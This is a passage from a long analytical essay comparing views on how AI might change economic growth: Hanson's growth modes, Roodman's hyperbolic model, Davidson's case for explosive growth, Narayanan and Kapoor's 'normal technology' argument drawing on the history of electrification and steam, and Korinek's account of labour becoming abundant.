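Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which means the change was sharp. He thought this reasonable because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. For the change to industry he estimated 0.094, which means it was very slow. Farming and industry helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and farms used industrial technology.

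Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't start sooner is that a new growth mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. The new mode can then remain a small, fast-growing part of the old economy for a long time. He suggested that science was the early form of the industrial mode, because the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. He called this evidence weak.

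### How he gets a doubling in two weeks

The industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. If the next mode grows 144 times faster than industry, as industry did compared with farming, output would double every 16 days, or every 9 days with the factor of 246 between hunting and farming. Hanson took a third factor from evolution. The largest animal brains had doubled in size about every 34 million years, which is about 150 times slower than the hunting economy grew, and a further speedup of 150 would give a doubling time of 15 days.

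As an illustration, Hanson supposed that a mode of this kind first had a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047, the economy would then have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040. In the more guarded abstract of the final version, from December 2000, he says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days within a century.

The three answers agree closely, but all start from a doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson's fit treats industrialisation as only half complete in 2020. In his formula, the growth rate at the halfway point is the average of the old and new rates, so output should have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year in 2020 and rising towards 11 percent. According to Open Philanthropy, world output took 19 years to double, ending in 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year. DeLong's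 preferred series also allows for better and more varied goods, but that adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

Using observed growth rates makes the next mode less extreme. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson says that output has been doubling about every 15 years, some sixty times faster than under farming. Another speedup of that size would make output double about every three months. His earlier fit with four curves puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. That fit has the same number of adjustable values as the three-mode version and an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7.

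Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900. In his series, world output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The four-curve version, which has less dramatic implications, forecast 35-fold growth, while the three-mode version, which he preferred, forecast 22-fold.

Hanson also tried to estimate when the next mode would arrive. Hunting had multiplied world output by nearly 500 before farming took over, and farming had multiplied it by about 200. Industry had already multiplied it by nearly 600, so by that measure the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson concluded that his estimates of when the next mode would arrive were less reliable than his estimates of how fast it would grow.

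### Farming as a precedent

Farming is the only other transition on the scale of industrialisation. People in the Near East were growing cereals by about 9000 BC, and farming reached Britain around 4000 BC. Hanson dates the transition to 4856 BC, when farming's contribution to world output passed that of hunting, thousands of years after the first farms. His "sharp" transition is sharp only compared with the two million years before it. With the world economy doubling every 909 years, someone who lived to sixty would have seen it grow by about 5 percent, far too little to notice.

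In a discussion of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a good explanation for why growth sped up. He suggested dividing food into what people find and what they make. The amount they find fluctuates but hardly grows, while the amount they make can keep growing because farmers can clear more land, breed better crops and keep more animals. Once people make more food than they find, the total grows at the rate of the food they make. He thought nobody had as convincing a reason for any later sudden change, including industrialisation, for which there are far too many explanations.

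The same thing could happen with AI. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it is a tenth of the whole, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. The cause that made farming a turning point would be present again, because machines can make more machines, while the hours in a worker's day are fixed. But the automated part would have to keep its pace as it grew. Hanson points out that processes in an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as they become limited by the size of everything else. Farming is one of the few that escaped that limit.

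Farming also shows that faster growth need not make people richer. For thousands of years, nearly all the extra output fed more people at about the same standard of living.

### One accelerating curve

The rival view is that growth sped up continuously rather than in steps. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also uses DeLong's series, and finds that the growth rate rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. On this view, each doubling of the economy came sooner than the last and didn't need a new way of living to start it.

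In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used three equations to argue that growth speeds up because more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people.

Let P be population, A the level of technology and Y output. Land is limited, so each extra worker adds a little less than the one before:

Y = A × P^α, with α between 0 and 1.

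The economy is Malthusian, which means that population grows until income per head is back at some subsistence level m. Dividing output by population gives

A × P^(α−1) = m, and therefore P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

Technology thus determines the size of the population. If α is one half, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 2 percent more people.

The last equation is about ideas. Each person has the same small chance of thinking of something useful, and once someone has, everybody can use it. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people:

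growth rate of A = g × P.

Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, these combine into

growth rate of P = c × P, where c = g/(1−α).

Because the right-hand side contains P, the growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it would stay constant. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and so on. However many of these times are added together, the total never exceeds 2,000 years. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into a limited time, which makes the growth hyperbolic. The exact solution is P = 1/(c × (T − t)), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity.

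The result depends on every link in the loop. If ideas stay in the village where someone had them, a larger world population doesn't speed up technological progress. If people respond to higher income by having fewer children, as they did in the industrial countries, higher output no longer leads to a larger population.

### Roodman's model and the year 2047

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took the smooth version furthest. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, generalised the equation to

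growth rate of Y = s × Y^B.

If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, each doubling takes 2^−B times as long as the last, and the quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this form to world population in 1960. Kremer's estimates of B, also for population, were slightly above 1.

Roodman preferred output to population because he considered it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His main series runs from 10,000 BC to 2019. It begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion. For income per head, he relied on the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates go back to AD 1 but have wide gaps. Roodman filled the early gaps by assuming that income per head moved with population. He admits that this assumption can be wrong. In his series, income per head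 falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, from $551 to $541, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after so many people died.

Earlier studies had fitted a clean curve and treated history's departures from it as errors. Roodman borrowed mathematics from finance, where people use it to price options, and let a random shock strike at every moment. In rough form:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + shock,

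where δ is a steady rate of loss or gain. A shock has lasting effects in this model. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because a smaller economy innovates less. Starting from 10,000 BC, Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories. In one, output had gone to infinity by 3000 BC, and in others it still had not by AD 5000.

Roodman had hoped that including chance would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but it made almost no difference. His estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Starting from the output of 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it would never come was about 1 in 10^69. Other choices of data moved the median date to between 2041 and 2060. When he began the series at one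 million BC, the fitted model gave early humans a 98 percent chance of never taking off.

Roodman then tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date, simulating many continuations, and checking where the true figure fell among them. The figure for 1820 was higher than about 95 percent of the simulations, and those for 1870 and 1913 were also above 90 percent. All the figures from 1990 on were low. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, without such runs of high and low figures. Growth was too fast for a smooth curve in the nineteenth century and has been too slow for one in recent decades. On the curve that ends in 2047, output would double between 2019 and about 2028, which requires growth of 8 percent a year, but growth since 2019 has been nearer 3 percent.

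The case for the model therefore rests more on theory than on fit. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, the economy settles into steady growth because Solow assumed that technology and the workforce improve or grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy does. Roodman drops that assumption in an example on the Open Philanthropy site. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. With four times as much output to reinvest, the economy then adds 4 units to each input, raising it from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

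Roodman does not believe that output will be infinite in 2047. He thinks the infinity shows that the model omits something that once mattered little but no longer does. For example, new inventions take time to spread, but in the equations they spread instantly. Energy and natural resources are also limited. When he let economic activity use up natural resources in one simulation, the explosion turned almost at once into a collapse. People would also change their behaviour in response to such events, but his equations hold behaviour fixed. He concludes that the system tends to either explode or collapse. In his account for Open Philanthropy, he suggests that a model of long-run growth can be realistic or stable, but not both.

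### Growth above 30 percent a year

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, asked how much of this to believe. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, which is about ten times today's rate and fast enough to double output in under three years. He considered three arguments that such growth could happen before 2100.

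One argument for explosive growth is based on the long-run record. Growth has risen over ten thousand years, and Roodman's model gives an even chance that it will pass 30 percent a year by 2043. A second argument comes from economic theory. Kremer's loop ended in industrial countries when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more machines, and machines that can do research would speed up technology as more people once did. Many standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers in every task. The third argument is that economists understand long-run growth too poorly to rule out such a change. They have no settled explanation even for the steady growth of the past century or two.

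Davidson also set out the case against explosive growth. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate much. New ideas seem to be getting harder to find, so each advance takes more researchers. The theoretical models produce explosive growth only if machines take over nearly all tasks, since a few that only people can do might hold back the rest. He concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible but far from certain.

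Roodman partly answers the concern that ideas get harder to find. Even if each advance costs more than the last, a growing economy can spend more on looking for the next one. The outcome depends on whether the cost or the spending grows faster, and explosive growth remains possible in his model.

Of Davidson's three arguments, the one from theory seems the strongest to me only in the sense that it includes a cause, though it doesn't include any dates.

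 The extrapolation does supply a date, but it carries the curve across a period in which the loop that produced the curve was broken.

### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined the data behind these models and found very little support for hyperbolic growth. Growth did rise in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend, and he thought a single jump fitted the evidence at least as well. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Output figures for the period before about 1800 are no better, because they are mostly population figures multiplied by a guess at income per person.

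The apparent acceleration in population growth before 1500 depends on the estimate for AD 1. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, which imply growth of about 0.04 percent a year before AD 1 and 0.06 percent afterwards. But nobody can rule out that the true AD 1 figure was 50 percent higher, at 255 million, in which case growth slowed from about 0.04 percent a year to 0.03 percent.

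Garfinkel also doubted the mechanism. He thought Kremer's model exaggerated the role of innovation before modern times, when much growth came from clearing more land and from crops and animals spreading to new places. He also found that more recent data might put a key value in the model at a level where growth is no longer hyperbolic.

Christiano accepted that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 were too poor to use, but he thought this removed only one of several pieces of evidence. Growth did accelerate after 1500, where the data are better, and three separate exponentials fit that period badly even though they have more adjustable values than a single curve and so should fit better. He added that people believe in distinct revolutions largely because of the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a neat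 sum of exponentials, and that the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which could happen only once, had also raised populations after 1500.

Roodman's reply was mostly about method. Garfinkel had tested Kremer's case, B = 1, in which the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. But any B above 0 leads to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out acceleration.

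He also objected to saying that a model fits "roughly" or "better" without stating what errors it allows. Any curve fits any data if one calls the gaps between them noise. To test a curve, one has to say what the errors should look like, usually that each is independent of the one before. If the curve flattens out in 1950 but population keeps rising, every later error has the same sign, which shows that the curve is wrong. Kremer had checked for such patterns, and Roodman thought Garfinkel had been too quick to dismiss Kremer's results.

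Roodman is right about this, and his own model is an example, since the runs of high and low figures after 1800 count against it. He said he was open to growth having come in episodes. But a statistical test can't correct bad data. Scholars have copied and adjusted one another's estimates of ancient population for decades, so a model may fit those estimates closely only because the scholars shared an idea of how populations grow. Roodman conceded that, with data this bad, elaborate mathematics did not obviously give more insight than verbal argument.

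### A curve or a sample of two

The dispute matters because the two views support different kinds of forecast. If growth follows a curve that depends in a stable way on the size of the economy, anyone who knows the present size can calculate what should follow and roughly when, as Roodman did.

The step view provides much less basis for forecasting. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the modern phase is plainly shorter and faster than those before it, which could reflect continuous acceleration or a new growth mode. If it is a new mode, there have been only two such changes from which to judge whether another will follow. If Hanson's two speed-ups, of 246 and 144 times, are typical draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95 percent range for the next mode runs from half the industrial growth rate to about 70,000 times that rate. Adding the evolution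 of animal brains as a third case narrows the range to between 40 and 760 times. Most of the precision in Hanson's forecast therefore comes from counting brain growth as if it were an earlier stage of the economy.

Roodman pointed out that the steps would also end in a singularity if Hanson's pattern continued, because the growth mode after next would follow the next one within days and the economy would then double in seconds. Under the step view, a third jump could also come next year or never. Christiano's conclusion from the long-run record was "maybe, maybe not", which he still considered a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

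Farming removed the limit that wild food had set, and Kremer's loop lasted as long as more output led to more people with ideas. AI would be a comparable cause if output could buy more machine research without waiting for more human researchers. That depends on what the machines can do and how quickly firms adopt them. Population estimates for the past ten thousand years contain no information about these two factors, so both pictures leave the question open.

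## The view that AI will spread like steam and electricity

People who hold the third view focus on how quickly firms adopt new technology. They class AI with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and that prompts further inventions. Steam and electricity each took decades to raise productivity by much, and they expect AI to take decades too, even if the technology itself improves quickly.

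### From a new model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, with people and organisations in control throughout. They describe this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

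A new model changes little until someone builds it into a product and other people reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor took this distinction between invention and use from research on how innovations spread. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages. The online law journal Jotwell illustrates a simpler version with legal work, and its example can be extended to all four. A developer trains a better language model (invention), a software company turns it into a legal research tool (application), and some lawyers start using the tool (early adoption). Firms and courts then change their staffing, fees and rules because the tool exists. Narayanan calls this adaptation, and most of the economic gain comes only after it.

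A different obstacle slows each stage. Developers need to learn from how people use their systems. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* takes the argument to mean that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is in wide use. For applications, the main obstacle is reliability. If a tool reads 95 contracts in 100 correctly but nobody knows which five it got wrong, a lawyer still has to check all of them. Kapoor and Narayanan returned to reliability in a February 2026 paper with several coauthors. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the paper proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

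Early adopters have to find out what a tool is good for, and many never try. A September 2025 guide to the essay, published in the pair's newsletter (also called AI as Normal Technology), distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company deploys a new capability when it gives people access, and the capability diffuses only as people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

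Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many people to act together. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay have become obvious. Adoption is particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous, and Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* highlights the essay's point that many applied systems still use decades-old statistical tools.

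Adaptation can also use up the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents at half the cost, each may file twice as many, and the judge still has to read them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of competition already absorbs much of what AI could contribute to law and scientific research. They and Justin Curl discuss the legal case at greater length in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (February 2026).

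Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast does not assume that AI will stop improving. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people, and some of them adopted the "normal technology" view as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that they might not have understood the view, since neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against it.

This makes the view hard to test. The guide calls its central claim very weak, almost a tautology: a long chain of causes runs from a new capability to its effects on society, and people can intervene all along it. The claim that this chain will take decades is much stronger, and someone could accept the chain but expect it to take five years. Narayanan and Kapoor do plan a partial test. They want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that would show when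 agents have become capable enough to transform a given field. If agents reached that level and the field still changed slowly, that would suggest the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe are real.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

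### How factories took up electricity

The belief that adaptation takes decades rests largely on what happened in American factories. David (1990), an economic historian at Stanford, described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a short paper about why computers had not yet done much for productivity. (A dynamo is an electric generator.)

Late nineteenth-century factories were usually powered by one central waterwheel, turbine or steam engine. It turned long shafts that ran through the building, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built steam-powered factories on many floors around the engine, according to the History News Network, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Each machine had to stand where a shaft could reach it, even if that did not suit the order of the work.

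Electric motors replaced this arrangement in three steps, which Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* pieces together from journals of the period. First, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They then adopted group drive, dividing the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally, under unit drive, every machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

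Summarizing David's work in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau notes that changing the engine alone brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. Electric drive saved a little energy and sometimes some money. Unit drive was worth far more, because a building without heavy overhead shafts could be light and single-storey, and managers could arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. But to get this benefit, an owner had to redesign the factory and often build a new one. Someone with a sound four-storey mill had good reason to wait until it wore out.

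Edison's lamp dates from 1879, and by 1881 New York and London had generating stations. In 1900 steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the power for factory machines, and electric motors less than 5 percent. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, a figure from David that *Faster, Please!* repeats in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Motors supplied about half of factory power around 1920 and more than three-quarters by 1929, some 45 years after a factory first used one.

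Productivity in American manufacturing rose late and then quickly. By Devine's figures, output per hour rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and 72 percent over the next decade. In that second decade, output grew 64 percent, while hours worked fell 5 percent and the capital stock grew only 8 percent. Output per unit of capital had halved over the previous forty years.

David compared this with a puzzle of his own time, the Solow paradox, named after Robert Solow's remark that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos. The first electric lamps were about as old then as the first microprocessors were when he wrote. He also warned that the comparison would have many limitations if taken very literally.

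Electricity was only one cause of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Large companies run by salaried managers were maturing in the same years, and Devine cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who thought their better coordination raised productivity. In the early 1920s Henry Ford bought into mining, timber, glass, shipping and railways, and within five years he cut the time from ore in the ground to finished car from 14 days to 3.4 days. Electric motors helped inside his factories, but they do not explain his control over mines and railways.

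The long delay also had more than one cause. Some factory owners installed a motor and kept their shafts, which is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view because these owners had electricity and still did not reorganise. But in 1900 nearly all factory power came from other sources, so most of the first twenty years passed before adaptation could begin. Much of that time went into building power stations, laying cables and making motors affordable. Redesigning factories, which has the closest counterpart in AI, took only part of the forty years.

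### How little steam did at first

Steam took about twice as long. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated how much steam added each year to the growth of British output per worker, counting both the growing number of engines and the falling cost of their power.

In his figures for 1870 to 1910, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year and engines earned 2.2 percent of national income, so the additional engines contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national output, which is about 0.05 points a year over forty years. Engines therefore contributed a total of 0.14 points a year.

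The table gives Crafts's estimates for each period, in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed most to economy-wide growth about eighty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and it contributed almost nothing during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts leaves out indirect benefits, such as better engines encouraging manufacturers to gather in cities. He expects that these also came mostly after 1850, so including them would make the delay even clearer.

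Steam power spread slowly mainly because the engines were not good enough. Water power was cheaper for many purposes, and as late as 1830 British industry got as much power from water as from steam. An early Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to do the work that Watt's engine did with 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. Textile mills could not use high pressure economically until they got a better boiler in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

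Steam and electricity were both slow to affect the economy, but largely for different reasons. The steam engine itself took most of a century to become cheap and efficient. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the delay came at the stages of invention and application, whereas they forecast that AI's effects will be slow even if invention is fast. The history of steam does little to support that forecast, but it does show that a technology can be famous for decades before it matters much to the economy.

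The delays have also been getting shorter. Crafts puts the lag at about eighty years for steam and forty for electricity. Information technology was quicker still. It added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain, at a time when people were complaining that computers had no effect. Some of the difference comes from how American statisticians measure computer prices, but by Crafts's reckoning this accounts for only about 0.2 points. He suggested that the real paradox was how much people had expected of computers. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to assume that the delay will always last decades.

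### What AI has that electricity lacked

AI can help people put it to use, which electricity could not. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, suggest a new way to organise an office and teach the staff to use it. Engineers and managers had to work out unit drive by themselves, and every factory needed people who understood both motors and the work done there. If a shortage of people who could design an electric factory caused part of the delay in the 1900s, AI may spread with less of that delay.

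AI also needs no new wires to each customer. Companies have to build data centres, but a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, through computers and phones they already own. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they were wrong to think that people felt overwhelmed by AI because any change seems larger while it is going on. They contrast AI with the dial-up internet of the 1990s, when families had to wait for the price of a computer to fall, and many had tried the internet at work or at a friend's house before they paid for it. People who use AI have had no such waiting period, and keep having to decide whether to use new capabilities.

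Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because it removed one step among many. A hospital that could install a diagnostic system immediately would still have to settle who was responsible for its mistakes. The guide cites malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as reasons why doctors do not hand their decisions to a chatbot. It also argues that earlier technology has already sped up the parts of a job that AI does well, so something else usually holds up the work, often a legal requirement. In Krugman's *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson similarly says that such technologies usually bring benefits only after firms have retrained people and changed how they do business. According to the IMF (2025), steam meant moving workers into factories, electricity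 meant new production lines, and information technology meant a different kind of office.

This reply is strong for medicine, aviation and the courts, where the law holds a particular person responsible for a decision, but weaker for advertising, translation or software, where few rules apply and a new company can organise itself around AI from the start. A manufacturer who built a new plant in 1920 did not have to wait for an old one to wear out, and a new company today doesn't even need a building. Diffusion may therefore take a few years in some industries and a generation in others, so a single average would be misleading.

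The most serious disagreement is about AI that improves AI. Scott Alexander, who replied to Chiang, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds itself up and superhuman systems soon follow. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this possibility. They replied that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system and remain even if its design improves. Regulators, for example, take as long to approve a drug discovered by a highly capable AI as any other drug.

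*Lab vs. Life* questions whether AI has to be in wide use before it can get better. It reports a suggestion that a system with superhuman programming skill may have acquired general abilities along the way, which would let it improve quickly in other fields with little feedback from the world. If so, the limit on invention would disappear while the limits on adoption remained. Companies would then be adopting systems far better than today's, so they would gain more by reorganising. An owner who could save 5 percent by rebuilding a factory might wait, but few would wait if rebuilding doubled output.

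Narayanan and Kapoor think that researchers are nowhere near self-improving AI, but they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves self-improving AI. They also decline to predict what will follow the period they describe. They say that someone at the start of the First Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted computers.

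### Krugman's other two booms

Writers on AI may have relied too much on the analogy with electrification. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, says that several smart observers have drawn heavily on it. He considers it a good choice because it helped economists understand why information technology took so long to raise productivity. But he would give as much weight to the great productivity boom after the Second World War and to the boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s.

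No radical new technology drove the postwar boom, and Krugman calls it a mystery. It may have happened because firms were still learning to use electricity and the petrol engine, which would make it another example of slow diffusion. If it had other causes, then rapid growth can come without a new technology. A rise in productivity some decades after an invention, including the rise in the 1920s, would then be weaker evidence that the invention caused it.

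The information technology boom did follow a long delay, as David's comparison suggested, but it faded after about ten years. A firm that had read David in 1990 and reorganised itself around computers might have expected decades of rapid growth across the economy, as after 1919. In an older newspaper column, Krugman compared American productivity growth over successive 25-year periods and found no great boom after the rise of the internet.

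A slow start for AI would be consistent with either a large later effect or a small one. People often cite electrification to reassure investors that a technology with few results so far will pay off later, but economists study electrification because it succeeded. A technology that spread slowly and then disappointed looks much the same in its first twenty years.

### Control, misuse and policy

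Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that people can keep control of AI, though not because of diffusion. They think people can control an AI system without first solving alignment, the problem of giving it aims that match what people want, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard. Wladawsky-Berger quotes their distinction between a system's capability and its power. For example, an agent may be able to plan a large purchase, but it cannot make one without access to the company's account. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI in this way.

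The history of factory electrification offers no evidence about whether AI will be easy to control. It shows that people were slow to adopt electric motors, which do not try to evade control. Someone could therefore accept everything that David and Devine found about factories and still doubt that control will be easy. The guide says that a reader can accept its economic argument and reject its safety argument.

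The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the pair are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but objects to calling something "normal" when it may change what it means to be human. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that the effects on jobs have been slow so far, but worries that AI keeps acquiring dangerous abilities, in computer attacks and biology for instance, that even its developers did not foresee. He thinks this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

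Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not need to wait for a large organisation to change its habits. The danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They argue for resilience, which means strengthening society's defences in many places so that no single failure is disastrous. They are wary of measures that restrict people before any harm has occurred, fall on companies instead of attackers, or bypass normal lawmaking.

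Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes force, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent, because the main techniques are public and a rival state can match the best systems within months. They accept milder measures, including voluntary tests before release that would give defenders time to prepare. But resilience depends on ordinary work that governments have so far been reluctant to fund, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if this continues, governments will be forced to take extraordinary measures anyway.

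## The view that no earlier change is a close precedent

Factories that installed steam engines or electric motors still needed people to feed the machines, repair them and decide what to make. People who hold the fourth view think this is the most important fact about earlier machines, because sufficiently capable AI could do those jobs too.

*The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel 2023), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, combines this view with the previous one. Garfinkel, who had earlier questioned the figures for ancient growth, thinks AI is starting to look like a general-purpose technology. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly. He adds that AI could become something rarer. If it eventually replaced human labour in most fields, he would expect a period of unusually profound change, and the closest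 analogues would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

The agricultural and industrial revolutions are close in size, but neither replaced human labour in most fields. Early farmers probably worked longer hours than foragers, and industrial cities drew in millions of workers. If Garfinkel's condition came true, the two revolutions would be precedents for how much could change, but not for what happens to people whose work nobody needs.

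Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter in July about a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The signatories included Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. The letter asked governments to prioritize research into AI's economic effects, which someone can support without expecting the largest effects.

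### How industrialisation made labour scarce

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has given the most detailed account of how transformative AI would differ from earlier changes. It appears in a summary of his research published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) and in a lecture, both titled *The Economics of Transformative AI*. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that he now leads research at Anthropic, a company that sells the technology.

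Korinek looks for the economy's bottleneck, the input whose shortage holds back everything else and whose suppliers can therefore charge a lot for it. In the Malthusian economy before industrialisation, the bottleneck was land. An extra worker produced roughly what he ate, and landowners held the power. Industrialisation brought machines and better methods, which people could keep adding to. The number of workers grew more slowly, so labour became the bottleneck and employers had to compete for it. Korinek credits this scarcity with the rise in living standards, which in advanced economies are about twenty times what they were before the Industrial Revolution.

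AI could undo this by letting companies manufacture labour. A firm that wanted more of it would build another server farm or more robots, and competition would push the wage for any job a machine can do towards the cost of the machine. This would reverse the Industrial Revolution's effect on workers. Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs or labour to keep its central role, and that both are only regularities of the past 200 years. In an interview with a German newspaper, summarised in HuffPost's *El economista que lleva 30 años estudiando IA*, he argued that economic and population growth, not technology by itself, created the new jobs of the industrial age.

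He also told the newspaper that there are no comparable precedents for modeling how many jobs will disappear. Yet his own argument has an imperfect precedent in the Malthusian world, where workers were poor because they were plentiful. When Malthusian wages fell below what it took to keep a family alive, the number of workers eventually fell too, and wages recovered. But nothing similar stops the cost of a machine from falling below the cost of feeding a person.

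Wages need not fall at first. Automation pushes them down, but better technology and more equipment make workers more valuable. Korinek and Suh model this as a race between automation and capital accumulation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If machines can do everything, wages collapse. Wages may also fall before then, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks until an extra worker there is worth no more than an extra machine.

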